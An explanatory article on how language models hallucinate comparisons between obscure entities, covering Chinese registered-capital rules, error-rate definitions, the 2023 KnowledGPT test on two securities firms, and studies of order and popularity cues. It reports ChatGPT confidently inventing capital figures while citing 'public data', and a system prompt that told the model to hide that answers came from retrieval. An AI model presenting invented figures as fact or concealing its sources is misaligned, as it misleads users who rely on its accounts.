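# Hallucinated comparisons: how language models compare obscure figures they do not know, and what retrieval changes

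## What a comparison question requires, and how errors are counted

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Its writing is fluent whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations often occur in answers to questions about little-known people, companies and things, and some of these questions ask for a comparison.

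Suppose a user asks which of two small Chinese companies, Lantern Ferry Packaging and Stone Heron Valve (both invented for this example), has the larger registered capital. The model answers that Stone Heron does, with 50 million yuan against Lantern Ferry's 30 million. The official register lists 20 million yuan for Stone Heron and 12 million for Lantern Ferry, so the model picked the right company but made up both numbers. This is a hallucinated comparison, a claim that one entity exceeds another on some quantity, made without reliable knowledge of the two values and often supported by invented figures. In a small 2023 test, researchers asked language models a question of this form about two real securities firms.

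### What registered capital is

Registered capital is the amount of capital recorded for a company in the official company register. The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines it differently for the two kinds of Chinese company. In a limited liability company, the usual form for a small firm, it is the total that the shareholders have promised to contribute, which they must pay within five years of the company's founding. In a joint stock company, it is the total share capital of the issued shares, and the founders must pay for their shares in full before the company is established.

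Paid-in capital is the part of registered capital that shareholders have already paid. In a young limited company, it can be far below the registered figure. If Stone Heron's owners had paid 2 million of their 20 million yuan and Lantern Ferry's had paid all 12 million, Lantern Ferry would have more paid-in capital despite its lower registered capital. The registration authority publishes registered capital through a national online system, where a limited company must also post its subscribed and paid-in amounts. Because registered capital is a promised amount, a general impression of a company's size is only a weak clue to it.

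A company's registered capital can also change, so a figure that was right in a model's training text may well be out of date by the time someone asks. Shareholders can raise or lower it by a two-thirds vote and must then register the change. To lower it, the company normally has to notify its creditors within ten days and publish an announcement within thirty. Many companies have had reason to lower it lately, because the 2023 revision, in force since July 2024, introduced the five-year deadline. Caixin's *Five-Year Subscription Period in New Company Law Sparks Controversy* (2024) reported a surge of capital-reduction notices in Chinese newspapers at the start of that year. According to the Beijing government's *Interpretation of the Provisions of the State Council* (2024), limited companies formed before the change whose payment schedules run more than five years past 1 July 2027 must shorten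 them by 30 June 2027, and the authorities may order a company to correct a registered capital that is plainly abnormal.

Language models may have little training text about a small private firm. The number normally appears on a register page, on the business licence and perhaps in a reduction notice. Journalists rarely mention it, and hardly anyone compares it with the same number for another small firm.

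### The steps of a sound answer

The first step is to establish which two companies the question concerns. Company names can differ by a single word or place name, so a similar name is not enough to identify a company. *会社登記管理実施弁法* (2025), the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the Chinese market regulator's registration rules, lists nine items that a business licence must show, including the name, the registered capital and the unified social credit code, an identification number for the organisation. A matching code confirms which company it is.

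The comparison then needs a value for each company. Both values must measure the same quantity, not registered capital for one and paid-in capital for the other, and must share a date, unit and currency. Chinese documents often state capital in units of ten thousand yuan, so a reader who overlooks the unit is off by a factor of 10,000. A company with foreign owners may give its capital in dollars. At seven yuan to the dollar, 3 million dollars is 21 million yuan, more than Stone Heron's 20 million, so a reader who overlooks the currency would pick the wrong company.

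With all that in place, the comparison is trivial. If a value is missing, the model should abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know, perhaps while reporting the one value it has. Exact values are not strictly necessary, because ranges are enough if they do not overlap. Someone who knows only that Lantern Ferry is below 15 million yuan and Stone Heron above 18 million can order them safely. For two companies that rarely appeared in a model's training data, though, the plausible ranges will usually overlap almost entirely.

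The answer may also be missing from the model's training data. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), Lehmann, Lee and colleagues asked models to compare rivers, cities, stadiums and other entities, and noted that for most pairs no direct comparison exists anywhere on the Web. Those entities were fairly popular, and a direct comparison of two obscure companies is even less likely to exist.

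### Parametric knowledge and retrieval

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from training alone, without consulting documents or search results. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, called the parameters of their text generator its "parametric memory", and researchers describe tests that rely on this memory as closed-book. Training makes some continuations of a text likelier than others, so a model tends to retain a fact well if it recurs in thousands of documents, and may retain almost nothing of a fact that occurs once. But a model that has processed many sentences about companies and their capital can still produce a plausible number of yuan for a firm it has never encountered. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues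 (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of factuality tests, remark that models often do not encode obscure entities, those that appear rarely in training text, well enough in their parameters. Parametric knowledge also stops at the date of the training data.

Retrieval means fetching documents, database entries or search results and giving them to the model before it answers. In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, a retriever scored the question against 21 million Wikipedia passages of about a hundred words each and selected the closest few. The generator then wrote its answer from the question and these passages. Replacing the passages updated what the system could answer without retraining. In the search test of Cheng and colleagues, the model decides when to query a web search engine, and the results are added to the text it is working from. An answer is grounded if the retrieved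 evidence supports its claims. Retrieval does not guarantee this, because the model can still draw on what is stored in its parameters. On one test set, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Answering beyond the evidence can help with well-known facts, but for an obscure company's capital it is likely to produce an invented figure.

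A comparison also requires retrieval to find two register entries instead of one. If each search finds the right entry 90% of the time, and the two searches succeed or fail independently, the model gets both entries for 81% of pairs. For another 18% it gets only one, and has to abstain or make up the other.

### Four outcomes, and what a coin flip scores

An answer that names a company and gives two figures can be right or wrong in its ordering and right or wrong in its figures. With the invented register entries of 20 million yuan for Stone Heron and 12 million for Lantern Ferry, and counting the figures as right only if both are right, the possibilities are these:

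| Ordering | Figures | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Stone Heron is larger, 20 million against 12 million |
| Right | Wrong | Stone Heron is larger, 50 million against 30 million |
| Wrong | Right | Lantern Ferry is larger, 12 million against 20 million |
| Wrong | Wrong | Lantern Ferry is larger, 80 million against 35 million |

A model can give correct figures and still choose the wrong company. This mismatch is obvious in a single answer, but harder to see when a tester asks for the choice and the figures in separate prompts. Lehmann and colleagues used separate prompts and found that models often made choices that contradicted their own figures. They measured this with internal consistency, which is how often a model's choice between two entities agrees with the figures it gives for each separately. Their "numerical accuracy" records whether the model's two figures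 put the entities in the right order, so figures of 50 million and 30 million would pass if the first entity is in fact larger. They analysed the size of the numerical errors separately.

The answer with the right company and invented figures is the troublesome one for anybody counting errors, because a tester who scores only the ordering marks it correct. A model that knows nothing about either company and picks at random will order half of all pairs correctly, whichever company is really larger. Suppose that a model knows the answer for a share *k* of the pairs and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

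*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, and therefore *k* = 2*a* − 1.

If a model guesses blindly on the pairs it doesn't know, a score of 70% means that it knows the answer for 40% of the pairs and that 30 of every 70 correct answers are lucky guesses. If its guesses are better than chance, for example because the more famous company is also the larger one, it knows even fewer. Cheng and colleagues excluded yes-or-no questions from their closed-book test because a model can guess the answers. The same objection applies to a choice between two named companies.

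Guessing both figures is much harder than guessing their order. Registered capital is often a round sum, so a guess will sometimes be right, but if one guess in ten is right and the two guesses are independent, both will be right one time in a hundred. Checking the figures therefore catches many guesses that checking only the order would miss. Common grading rules do not require this check. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of 1,000 short factual questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues instruct the automatic grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference answer. That is sensible for their questions, which ask for one fact. But if the reference answer to a comparison question were only "Stone Heron", a response naming Stone Heron would be marked correct even if both figures were invented.

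A tester who checks figures must decide how much error to allow. Haas and colleagues accept a margin of about 5% for very large quantities and require an exact match where a quantity is inherently exact. Registered capital is recorded as an exact figure, which is a reason to use the strict rule, although most users would forgive some rounding. The margin matters when two figures are nearly tied. If two companies have registered capital of 19.5 and 20 million yuan, an answer could put them in the wrong order and still have both figures counted as correct under a 5% margin.

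### Three denominators

When a model answers some questions wrongly and declines others, its errors can be counted in several ways. Most current tests build on the grading scheme in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas and colleagues later cleaned up that paper's questions. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and 24 wrongly, and declines 36. Its error rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions, or 24%. Wrong answers as a share of attempts, which excludes refusals, come to 37.5% (24 of 64). The hallucination rate, as most of the later discussion uses the term, is wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly, or 40% (24 of 60). It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer rather than declining when it lacks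 the right one.

The last column below shows how the same model would score if it guessed at random on the 36 questions it declined. Each question is a choice between two companies, so the column counts 18 of the guesses as right.

| Measure | Calculation | With 36 refusals | With 36 coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct / all questions | 40% | 58% |
| Error rate | wrong / all questions | 24% | 42% |
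| Wrong share of attempts | wrong / (correct + wrong) | 37.5% | 42% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong / (wrong + declined) | 40% | 100% |

Accuracy rises by 18 points although the model has learned nothing. The hallucination rate goes to 100%, as it does for any model that never declines to answer and makes at least one mistake, even if it gets 99 questions in 100 right. The rate measures how often a model declines when it would otherwise be wrong, and is a poor guide to how often a user will get a false answer.

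Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test of 6,000 questions, but also include partially correct answers in the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, keeps this definition. The measures diverge widely in the 2025 results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Since 81% of the remaining 61% is about 49%, it was wrong on roughly half of all questions. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. It was wrong on about 22% of all questions, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Other researchers define the hallucination rate differently. For example, one of the two hallucination rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026) has only the answered questions in its denominator.

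All of these rates are affected by the weakness of scoring by order alone, which is that lucky guesses count as correct. Suppose the 100 questions in the example were comparisons graded only on the ordering, and all 24 wrong answers were blind guesses. A blind guess is right about half the time, so about 24 of the 40 correct answers were probably guesses too. The model would then have made about 48 hallucinated comparisons, twice the number counted in its 24% error rate.

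## Two securities firms: a 2023 test with and without a knowledge base

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *KnowledGPT*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and the weaker ChatGPT which of two Chinese stockbrokers has the larger registered capital, Dongwu Securities (Soochow Securities in English) or Xingye Securities (Industrial Securities). Each model answered once from parametric knowledge alone and once with access to a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as an entity, an attribute and a value. The paper came out in August 2023 and both models are now several generations old, but few other researchers have published a model's answers to exactly this question.

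Neither firm is truly obscure, since both trade on the Shanghai Stock Exchange and publish their accounts. 东吴证券's *2024 年度报告* (2025), Dongwu's annual report, gives revenue of 11.5 billion yuan and about 2.9 million wealth-management clients, and records changes in the firm's registered capital since 1993. A model has had far more chance to learn Dongwu's registered capital than that of a small private valve maker.

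### How the system finds a value

Wang and colleagues' system, also called KnowledGPT, works in three steps. In the first, the language model writes a short search program in Python. It is instructed not to answer the question at this stage. Besides ordinary Python, the program can use three special functions: one fetches a description of an entity, another fetches the value of an attribute, and the third looks for a relationship between two entities. For the two brokers, GPT-4 wrote a program that fetches Dongwu's registered capital, then Xingye's, and compares them. The wording in the knowledge base may differ from the user's, so each request includes a list of synonyms. GPT-4 supplied "registered capital" and "capital".

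In the second step, the system runs the program. It has to link each name to the right entry, which is called entity linking. The knowledge base's search function returns a list of candidates, and the language model reads a shortened description of each and picks one or none. In one of the paper's examples, the question was who wrote the words and music of *Li Bai*. The candidates included an eighth-century poet, a pop song and a video-game hero, and GPT-4 correctly picked the song.

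Company names cause similar trouble. Dongwu's annual report lists a subsidiary, Dongwu Innovation Capital Management, with a registered capital of 5.4 billion yuan, more than the parent's 4.97 billion. A system that linked to the wrong Dongwu would return a believable figure. Xingye also has a near-namesake, Fujian Xingye Bank. The securities firm began as the bank's securities department in 1991, according to United Ratings' *公司债券跟踪评级报告* (2018), a credit rating report on the firm's bonds.

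To find the attribute within the entry, the system converts the requested synonyms and the entry's attribute names into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and takes the closest match. For public knowledge bases it sets no minimum for how close the match must be, so it can return a value even when the entry lacks the attribute. In a question about the first Nobel Prizes, for example, GPT-4's program looked up Wilhelm Röntgen's award, and the system returned his occupation, physicist. GPT-4 worked out the prize anyway. A similar mismatch between two kinds of capital would be harder to spot. Dongwu's annual report gives the firm's net capital, a regulatory measure of a broker's financial strength, right next to its registered capital. At the end of 2024, the net capital was 28.3 billion yuan, almost six times the registered capital.

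In the third step, the language model reads what the program has fetched and writes the answer. If it judges the evidence insufficient, as it may after a failed search, it answers from its parametric knowledge instead. The instructions also tell the model to pretend that it came up with the retrieved knowledge itself and not to mention the source. Users therefore cannot tell from the answer whether a figure came from the knowledge base or the model's parameters, or how old it is.

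### The answers about registered capital

For questions in Chinese, the system searched CN-DBpedia, a large knowledge base that draws on Chinese Wikipedia and the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. It listed Dongwu's registered capital as 1.5 billion yuan, undated, and Xingye's as 6.697 billion yuan, dated 2018. Wang and colleagues also asked for Dongwu's capital alone in a separate question.

| Question | Model | Without the knowledge base | With the knowledge base |
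|---|---|---|---|
| What is Dongwu's registered capital? | GPT-4 | Declined | 1.5 billion yuan |
| What is Dongwu's registered capital? | ChatGPT | 10 billion yuan | 1.5 billion yuan |
| Which firm's is larger? | GPT-4 | Declined | Xingye's |
| Which firm's is larger? | ChatGPT | Dongwu's | No usable answer |

ChatGPT's answer to the comparison question is a hallucinated comparison, and it ranks the two firms in the wrong order. It named Dongwu without hedging and cited "public data" about the firm's registered capital. In the other question, it gave Dongwu's registered capital as 10 billion yuan, which is also false, since the real figure has never been much above 5 billion. The two answers are compatible, because 10 billion would be more than Xingye has. But the researchers did not ask for Xingye's capital separately, so we cannot fully check whether ChatGPT's answers were consistent.

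GPT-4 declined to answer both times and referred the user to the companies' websites or customer service. Its stated reason was that it could not provide "real-time" information, not that it lacked information about these firms. It may have learned to respond this way to questions about company data in general. On other subjects, GPT-4 gave false answers when it could have abstained, so its refusals here are weak evidence that it could detect gaps in its knowledge.

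With the knowledge base, GPT-4 named Xingye and gave no figures. ChatGPT easily retrieved the single figure but failed on the comparison because its reply was not in the format the system required. Retrieval removed its false answer but did not lead it to a correct one.

### Numbers compared as text

Wang and colleagues point out in an appendix that GPT-4's program had a flaw. The knowledge base returns values as text, such as "1.5 billion yuan", and the program compared them without first converting them to numbers. Python orders text by the first character, and uses the second only if the first ones are the same.

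This works for "1.5" and "6.697" because 1 comes before 6. If the knowledge base had contained ChatGPT's figure of 10 billion for Dongwu, the program would have compared "10" with "6.697" and treated 10 as smaller, again because 1 comes before 6. It would then have reported Xingye as larger, even though Xingye's figure was lower.

Text comparison orders two values correctly if they have the same unit and the same number of digits before the decimal point. If the numbers of digits differ, the result depends on the leading digits, which usually have little to do with size, and the program is right about half the time. It can therefore fail on the pairs that should be easiest. For example, it would rank a firm with 30 million yuan above one with 120 million. Different units also cause errors, so "900 million" ranks above "1.5 billion" because 9 comes after 1.

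The same flaw affected the other numerical comparison in the test, whether the basketball player Yao Ming is taller than Saber, a character in the Japanese game and anime *Fate/stay night*. The program compared "226 cm" with "154 cm" and again got the right order. Wang and colleagues call such results unreliable unless the system gains comparison functions that can handle and convert units. A programmer could easily fix the flaw, but until then it can spoil an answer even when the system has retrieved two correct values. The program adds its result to the retrieved evidence as a sentence, so with 10 and 6.697, GPT-4 would have received both figures along with the false statement that Xingye's capital was larger. GPT-4 might have detected the contradiction, but the test contained no such case.

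### What the firms' capital really was

The stored value for Dongwu was badly out of date. According to Dongwu's annual report, its registered capital was 1.5 billion yuan from August 2008 until the firm went public in late 2011, when it rose to 2 billion. Further share issues raised it to 2.7 billion in 2014 and to 3 billion in January 2016, where it stayed until 2020. Two more share issues brought it to 5,007,502,651 yuan in December 2021, and it was still at that level when Wang and colleagues published their paper. In March 2024 it fell slightly, to 4,968,702,837, because the company cancelled shares it had bought back.

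Xingye's stored registered capital of 6.697 billion yuan was correct for its date, since United Ratings gives the same figure for the end of March 2018. By 2023 the figure was too low. Xingye's shares have a face value of one yuan each, so its registered capital in yuan equals its number of issued shares. 兴业证券 (2023), the firm's summary of its 2022 annual report, gives 8,635,987,294 shares at the end of 2022. The number was the same at the end of 2023, according to 兴业证券's *2023年度利润分配预案公告* (2024), a dividend notice, and at the end of 2024, according to 兴业证券's *2024 年度报告* (2025), the annual report.

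| Values in billions of yuan | Dongwu | Xingye | Xingye's as a multiple of Dongwu's |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the knowledge base | 1.5 | 6.697 | 4.5 |
| Actual, 2018 | 3.0 | 6.697 | 2.2 |
| Actual, August 2023 | 5.008 | 8.636 | 1.7 |

Xingye's capital is larger in every row, so GPT-4 answered the comparison question correctly, although one of the values behind its answer was more than a decade old. Even Xingye's 2018 figure exceeds every amount listed in Dongwu's report, so mixing figures from different years from 2018 onwards would not have reversed the order. With two firms closer in size, an error like the one for Dongwu, whose stored value of 1.5 billion was 30% of the true 2023 figure, could easily have reversed it.

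The results were worse for the question about Dongwu alone. With the knowledge base, both models answered 1.5 billion yuan, and the graders gave GPT-4's answer full marks. The answer was grounded in the retrieved evidence but false. Without the knowledge base, GPT-4 had declined to answer and warned that it could not give current data. Retrieval therefore replaced a sensible refusal with a wrong number, and the instruction to hide the source made the error harder for a user to catch. ChatGPT went from one wrong number to another, though 1.5 billion had once been correct.

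### Eleven questions, counted again

The two questions about registered capital were among eleven that the researchers wrote about facts in CN-DBpedia. When the models answered directly, without the knowledge base, human graders marked four of GPT-4's answers and four of ChatGPT's as correct. With the knowledge base, GPT-4 answered all eleven correctly, and ChatGPT again answered four correctly.

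Wang and colleagues count both false statements and admissions of ignorance as failures, so the seven failures each in the first result are not necessarily all hallucinations. They print all the answers and mark the two kinds of failure in different colours. The table below sorts GPT-4's direct answers by what was wrong with them. The paper does not list which four answers the graders accepted, but the four at the bottom are clearly right.

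| Question | GPT-4's direct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dongwu's registered capital | Declined | Refusal |
| Larger registered capital, Dongwu or Xingye | Declined | Refusal |
| A résumé for Sun Maosong, a computer scientist | A template with "XX University" where the facts should be | Unhelpful |
| Titles of the poet who wrote *Quiet Night Thoughts* | The right poet, with some untrue titles | False |
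| Birth date of Albert II's father | Albert I, 8 April 1875 | False |
| Whether one person wrote and arranged the song *Li Bai* | No, with a list of the wrong musicians | False |
| Relationship between the singer Li Ronghao and Li Bai | No direct relationship | Misses the song |
| Historical figure behind Saber | King Arthur | Correct |
| Main ingredient of the dish Ants on a Tree, and Saber's voice actor | Vermicelli with minced pork, Ayako Kawasumi | Correct |
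| First Nobel Prize winners and their prizes | All six winners | Correct |
| Who is taller, Yao Ming or Saber | Yao Ming, 2.26 metres against 1.54 | Correct |

Three of the seven failures are clearly false answers. A fourth is debatable because Li Ronghao, a present-day singer, has no direct connection to the poet Li Bai but does have a well-known song called "Li Bai". The remaining three contain no invented facts. GPT-4's error rate was 27% or 36%, and its hallucination rate 43% or 57%, depending on whether the debatable answer is counted as false. Counting all seven failures as hallucinations would raise these rates to 64% and 100%.

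At least five of ChatGPT's seven failures were false answers, including the two about Dongwu. It also claimed that Albert II's father was born in 1819, listed Selma Lagerlöf and José Echegaray among the first Nobel laureates, and gave Li Bai the title "Poetry Sage", which belongs to Du Fu. Its error rate was therefore at least 45% and its hallucination rate at least 71%. The two models were equally accurate, but ChatGPT made up more answers, including on the two company questions, where GPT-4 abstained.

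ChatGPT's total stayed the same with the knowledge base, but its answers changed. It now gave the stored figure for Dongwu, but it returned nothing for the question about the song *Li Bai*, which it had correctly answered from memory as written and arranged by Li Ronghao. Its search programs could fetch the necessary facts for eight questions, compared with nine for GPT-4's. It linked only 13 of 19 names to the right entry, while GPT-4 linked all 22. Some of its programs used attribute names like "who is the father", which matched nothing. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller model, Llama-2-Chat-13B, which could not reliably produce programs in the right format.

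Even successful retrieval did not always help ChatGPT. For the question about Li Ronghao and Li Bai, the system retrieved a line listing the song *Li Bai* among Li Ronghao's representative works. Given this line, ChatGPT answered that the two are the same person, which is worse than its answer without any evidence. GPT-4, given the same line, mentioned the song but added that it is about the singer's relationship with Li Bai, which the line does not support. The graders still accepted GPT-4's answer, so full marks in this test did not require every claim to be grounded.

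### How much eleven questions can establish

ChatGPT's answers show that a widely used model could still invent a comparison of registered capital, and a figure for it, in 2023. The test is too small to show how often models did this. Only one of the eleven questions asks for a comparison of two companies, and the paper prints a single answer to it per model. On a second try, the same model might have declined to answer or picked Xingye by luck.

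The whole set is also too small for a good estimate. If the eleven questions were a random sample, four correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 11% to 69% (95% confidence interval). But the researchers chose the questions to demonstrate different kinds of search, not at random, and eight of the eleven involve Saber, Dongwu, or the name Li Bai. A model with a gap in its knowledge of one of these could fail several questions at once.

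The evidence that the knowledge base helped GPT-4 is stronger. By the graders' standard, seven answers went from failure to success and none went the other way. If the knowledge base had made no difference, and each change was equally likely to be for better or worse, all seven would go in the same direction only one time in 64. Marking the 1.5 billion yuan figure for Dongwu as wrong would still leave six improvements. But the researchers wrote the questions about facts they knew the knowledge base contained. A user who asks about two small private companies can't be sure it covers both, and if even one entry were missing, the model would have to rely on its own memory.

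Wang and colleagues also ran larger tests, which better measure how reliably KnowledGPT finds a fact. On 100 questions that each required a single fact from another Chinese knowledge base, which holds 43 million facts, it answered 92% correctly. A standard keyword search found the right fact for 71%, and a system that other researchers had trained for this kind of question scored 85%. On 59 questions that required a chain of facts, KnowledGPT scored 93% and the keyword search 44%. The researchers picked these 59 by hand to ensure that the knowledge base contained every fact they needed.

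In another test, the system had no ready-made knowledge base. For each of 25 questions, it received ten documents, extracted facts from them into a small knowledge base, and answered from that. It got all five comparison questions right and 15 of the other 20. The paper's example of a comparison question is which of two plants, Mimosa or Cryptocoryne, is a shrub. Answering it requires a fact about each plant, just as the capital question requires a fact about each firm. But it doesn't require ordering numbers, so the text-comparison flaw could not have shown up.

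The 92% is probably the most useful of these results for comparing two companies. At that rate, if the searches are independent, the system would find both companies' registered capital for about 85% of pairs. This estimate assumes the knowledge base has an entry for each company, and it counts an out-of-date value like Dongwu's as a success.

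## Rivers, cities and stadiums: how models choose the larger of two

To find out how a model arrives at its answers, researchers need to vary the questions systematically and collect thousands of comparisons with known answers. A single answer about two stockbrokers is not enough. Lehmann and colleagues did this in 2025 with ten open models, which anyone can download and run. They asked which of two rivers is longer, which of two stadiums holds more people, and similar questions about eight other kinds of entity. None of the questions concerned companies, but the task is the same because the model needs two numbers and has to determine which is larger.

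### Ten attributes and twelve prompts

The researchers took their data from Wikidata, a free public knowledge base. Seven of their lists have about 1,000 entries each: rivers by length, cities by population, stadiums by capacity, buildings and mountains by height, universities by enrolment, and people by social media followers. The other three cover the populations of 196 countries, the atomic numbers of 118 elements and the heat of 45 chilli peppers. When a list had too many candidates, the researchers kept the entities with the most page views. They then paired each entity with one random entity from the upper half of its list and one from the lower half, so the test contains both near ties and easy pairs.

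The researchers asked each model about every pair twelve times. They used three wordings that asked for the larger entity and three that asked for the smaller, and gave the two entities in both orders for each wording. The prompts told the model to reply with only a name, which left little room to abstain. In separate prompts, the researchers asked for each entity's value in three wordings and kept the figure to which the model gave the highest probability.

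Besides the numerical accuracy and internal consistency described in the first section, the researchers report pairwise accuracy, the share of choices that are correct. Suppose a model chooses the Rhine as longer than the Danube but, in the separate prompts, gives 1,500 km for the Rhine and 2,000 km for the Danube. Its choice is wrong, and the answer counts as inconsistent because the model's own figures correctly put the Danube ahead.

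The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and came from four families: Llama 3 from Meta, OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3 from Alibaba, and Mistral from the French company Mistral AI. All are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

### Choices that contradict the figures

Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy throughout, so the models would have done better by comparing their own two figures. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. Larger models chose better, but not always because they had better figures. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B (7 and 8 billion parameters) had higher numerical accuracy than much bigger models but still chose worse.

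Suppose, for illustration, that the figures a model gives order 80% of pairs correctly, and that its choice agrees with those figures 70% of the time, whether or not they are right. It follows a correct ordering in 56% of pairs (0.7 × 0.8) and departs from a wrong one in 6% (0.3 × 0.2), so it chooses correctly in 62%. If it always followed its figures, it would reach 80%. The 18-point loss comes from departing from them rather than from a lack of knowledge.

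Two choices in the method make the models' figures look somewhat more accurate than they were. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth. They also removed every comparison that lacked a usable choice or a usable figure. This hardly affected most models, but Llama3-8B gave no usable figure in 11.4% of cases on average, and in 47.6% for one attribute. A model probably fails to give a figure most often where it knows least, so the removal may explain part of Llama3-8B's good numerical score.

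Llama3-8B nevertheless named a winner almost every time, with a failure rate for choices that rounds to 0.0%. It therefore chose between entities for which it had given no usable number, although the study does not separate refusals from replies that the program could not read. OLMo2-1B always gave a figure. A model of that size can hardly know the capacities of 999 stadiums, so it must have invented many of its figures.

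### Order, fame and word association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues that might explain a model's choice in the many cases where the figures don't: which entity the question mentions first, which is more popular, and which has a name associated with large things.

The effect of popularity is hard to test because popularity is often a good guide to size. Mount Everest, for example, is famous for being the highest mountain. In the study's data, the more popular entity was also the larger one in 68% of country pairs, 65% of stadium pairs and 61% of river pairs. Someone who knew no river lengths but always picked the more famous river would score 61%. The formula *k* = 2*a* − 1, which assumes blind guessing, would put this person's knowledge at 22% of the answers. Popularity was no help for buildings (50%) and was misleading for chemical elements (24%), since many well-known elements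 are light.

To separate the cues from knowledge, the researchers built a balanced subset of the comparisons. They labelled each comparison with four yes-or-no features: whether the larger entity was the more popular one, whether it came first in the question, whether its name was closer to words for large things, and whether the model's own figures put the two entities in the right order. They then kept an equal number of comparisons from each of the sixteen possible combinations, so that any one feature could vary while the other three stayed evenly split. This discarded most of the data, leaving 3,872 of 18,322 river comparisons and 90 of 4,704 country comparisons for Qwen3-32B.

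They then calculated a risk ratio for each feature:

risk ratio = accuracy when the feature favours the right answer / accuracy when it does not

A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. Some models favour the first name and others the second, so the researchers report the ratio for order in whichever direction exceeds 1.

Order was the strongest of the three cues in every model. The ratio was almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. If a model is right 52% of the time overall, a ratio of 1.9 means it is right about 68% of the time when the larger entity is in the position the model picks more often, and 36% when it is not. Popularity had a smaller effect, with ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25. At a ratio of 1.2, a model that is right 55% of the time overall would be right 60% of the time when the larger entity is the more famous one and 50% when it is the less famous.

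To measure word association, the researchers used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed largely from which words appear together in text. They checked whether a river's name was closer to words like "longest" and "broadest" or to words like "shortest" and "narrow". By the same method, Mount Scenery, at 887 metres, seems higher than Half Dome, at 2,693 metres. The ratios were only about 1.05 to 1.15, and by the researchers' own estimate, a fairly weak hidden factor could account for the effects of popularity and association. The evidence for the effect of order is stronger, because they varied the order themselves, asking every question both ways.

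The fourth feature, whether the model's own figures were in the right order, mattered more in larger models, and its ratio reached about 1.5 in the largest. In most small and mid-sized models, it mattered less than the order of the names.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried to predict each model's choices from the three cues alone. They fitted a simple statistical formula separately for each model, wording and attribute. Random guesses would match the model's choices about half the time.

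| Model | Rivers | Cities | Stadiums | Average of all ten attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 64% | 60% | 57% | 59% |
| OLMo2-1B | 62% | 58% | 57% | 60% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70% | 66% | 65% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 69% | 66% | 67% |
| OLMo2-7B | 67% | 75% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama3-8B | 69% | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral-24B | 64% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| OLMo2-32B | 64% | 68% | 65% | 65% |
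| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 68% | 69% | 65% |

These percentages measure how predictable the choices were, not how many were correct. The smallest models have low percentages because many of their answers looked random, so neither the cues nor the models' own figures could predict them, though the cues did better than the figures. For the larger models, the figures predicted more, but the cues stayed competitive.

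### How the cues arise in training

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues traced the cues back through training by testing saved versions of four OLMo 2 models. The models first tended to pick whichever entity had appeared more often in the training text. Later they relied on position in the question, and only after that, if at all, on the true values. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never reached that last stage. The 13-billion-parameter model reached it after training on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the 32-billion-parameter model after 400 billion.

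At the end of the main training stage, the four models correctly named the larger of two countries 61%, 65%, 74% and 84.5% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest. The smallest model had scored 67% after 5 billion tokens, then fell to 44% after about 700 billion. Countries that appear often in text tend to be large, so choosing the more famous country improves accuracy, while choosing by position in the question does not.

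Chan and colleagues also trained much smaller models so they could change the training text. When they evened out how often each country appeared, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. When they included few or no worked comparisons, the models began choosing by position and never stopped. Models thus seem to fall back on position when they have not learned the values. Even a large model would be in a similar situation when comparing two obscure companies, although Chan and colleagues did not test this.

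The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so they could count how many choices changed with the order. The table gives three results for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Question | Choice changes with the order | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger country by area (end of main training stage) | 12.8% | 78.1% | 9.1% |
| University with more students (end of main training stage) | 37.5% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
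| More recently founded university (after 1 trillion tokens) | 35.0% | 34.6% | 30.4% |

When the model's choice changes with the order of the names, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. For country area, adding half of the 12.8% of pairs where the choice changed to the 78.1% where it was right both times gives the 84.5% accuracy reported above. For student numbers, the same calculation gives 72%, but the model was right in both orders for only 53% of pairs. Swapping the names is therefore an easy way to expose guesses, though it misses some. On founding dates, the model made the same choice in both orders for 65% of pairs but was right on barely more than half of those.

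### When a model follows its own figures

Larger models choose better, even though their figures are not always better. To find out why, Lehmann and colleagues examined comparisons in which a model's figures pointed to one entity and the cues to the other. The larger models tended to follow their figures when these were far apart, close to the truth and stable across different wordings of the question. In the smallest models, these properties made little difference.

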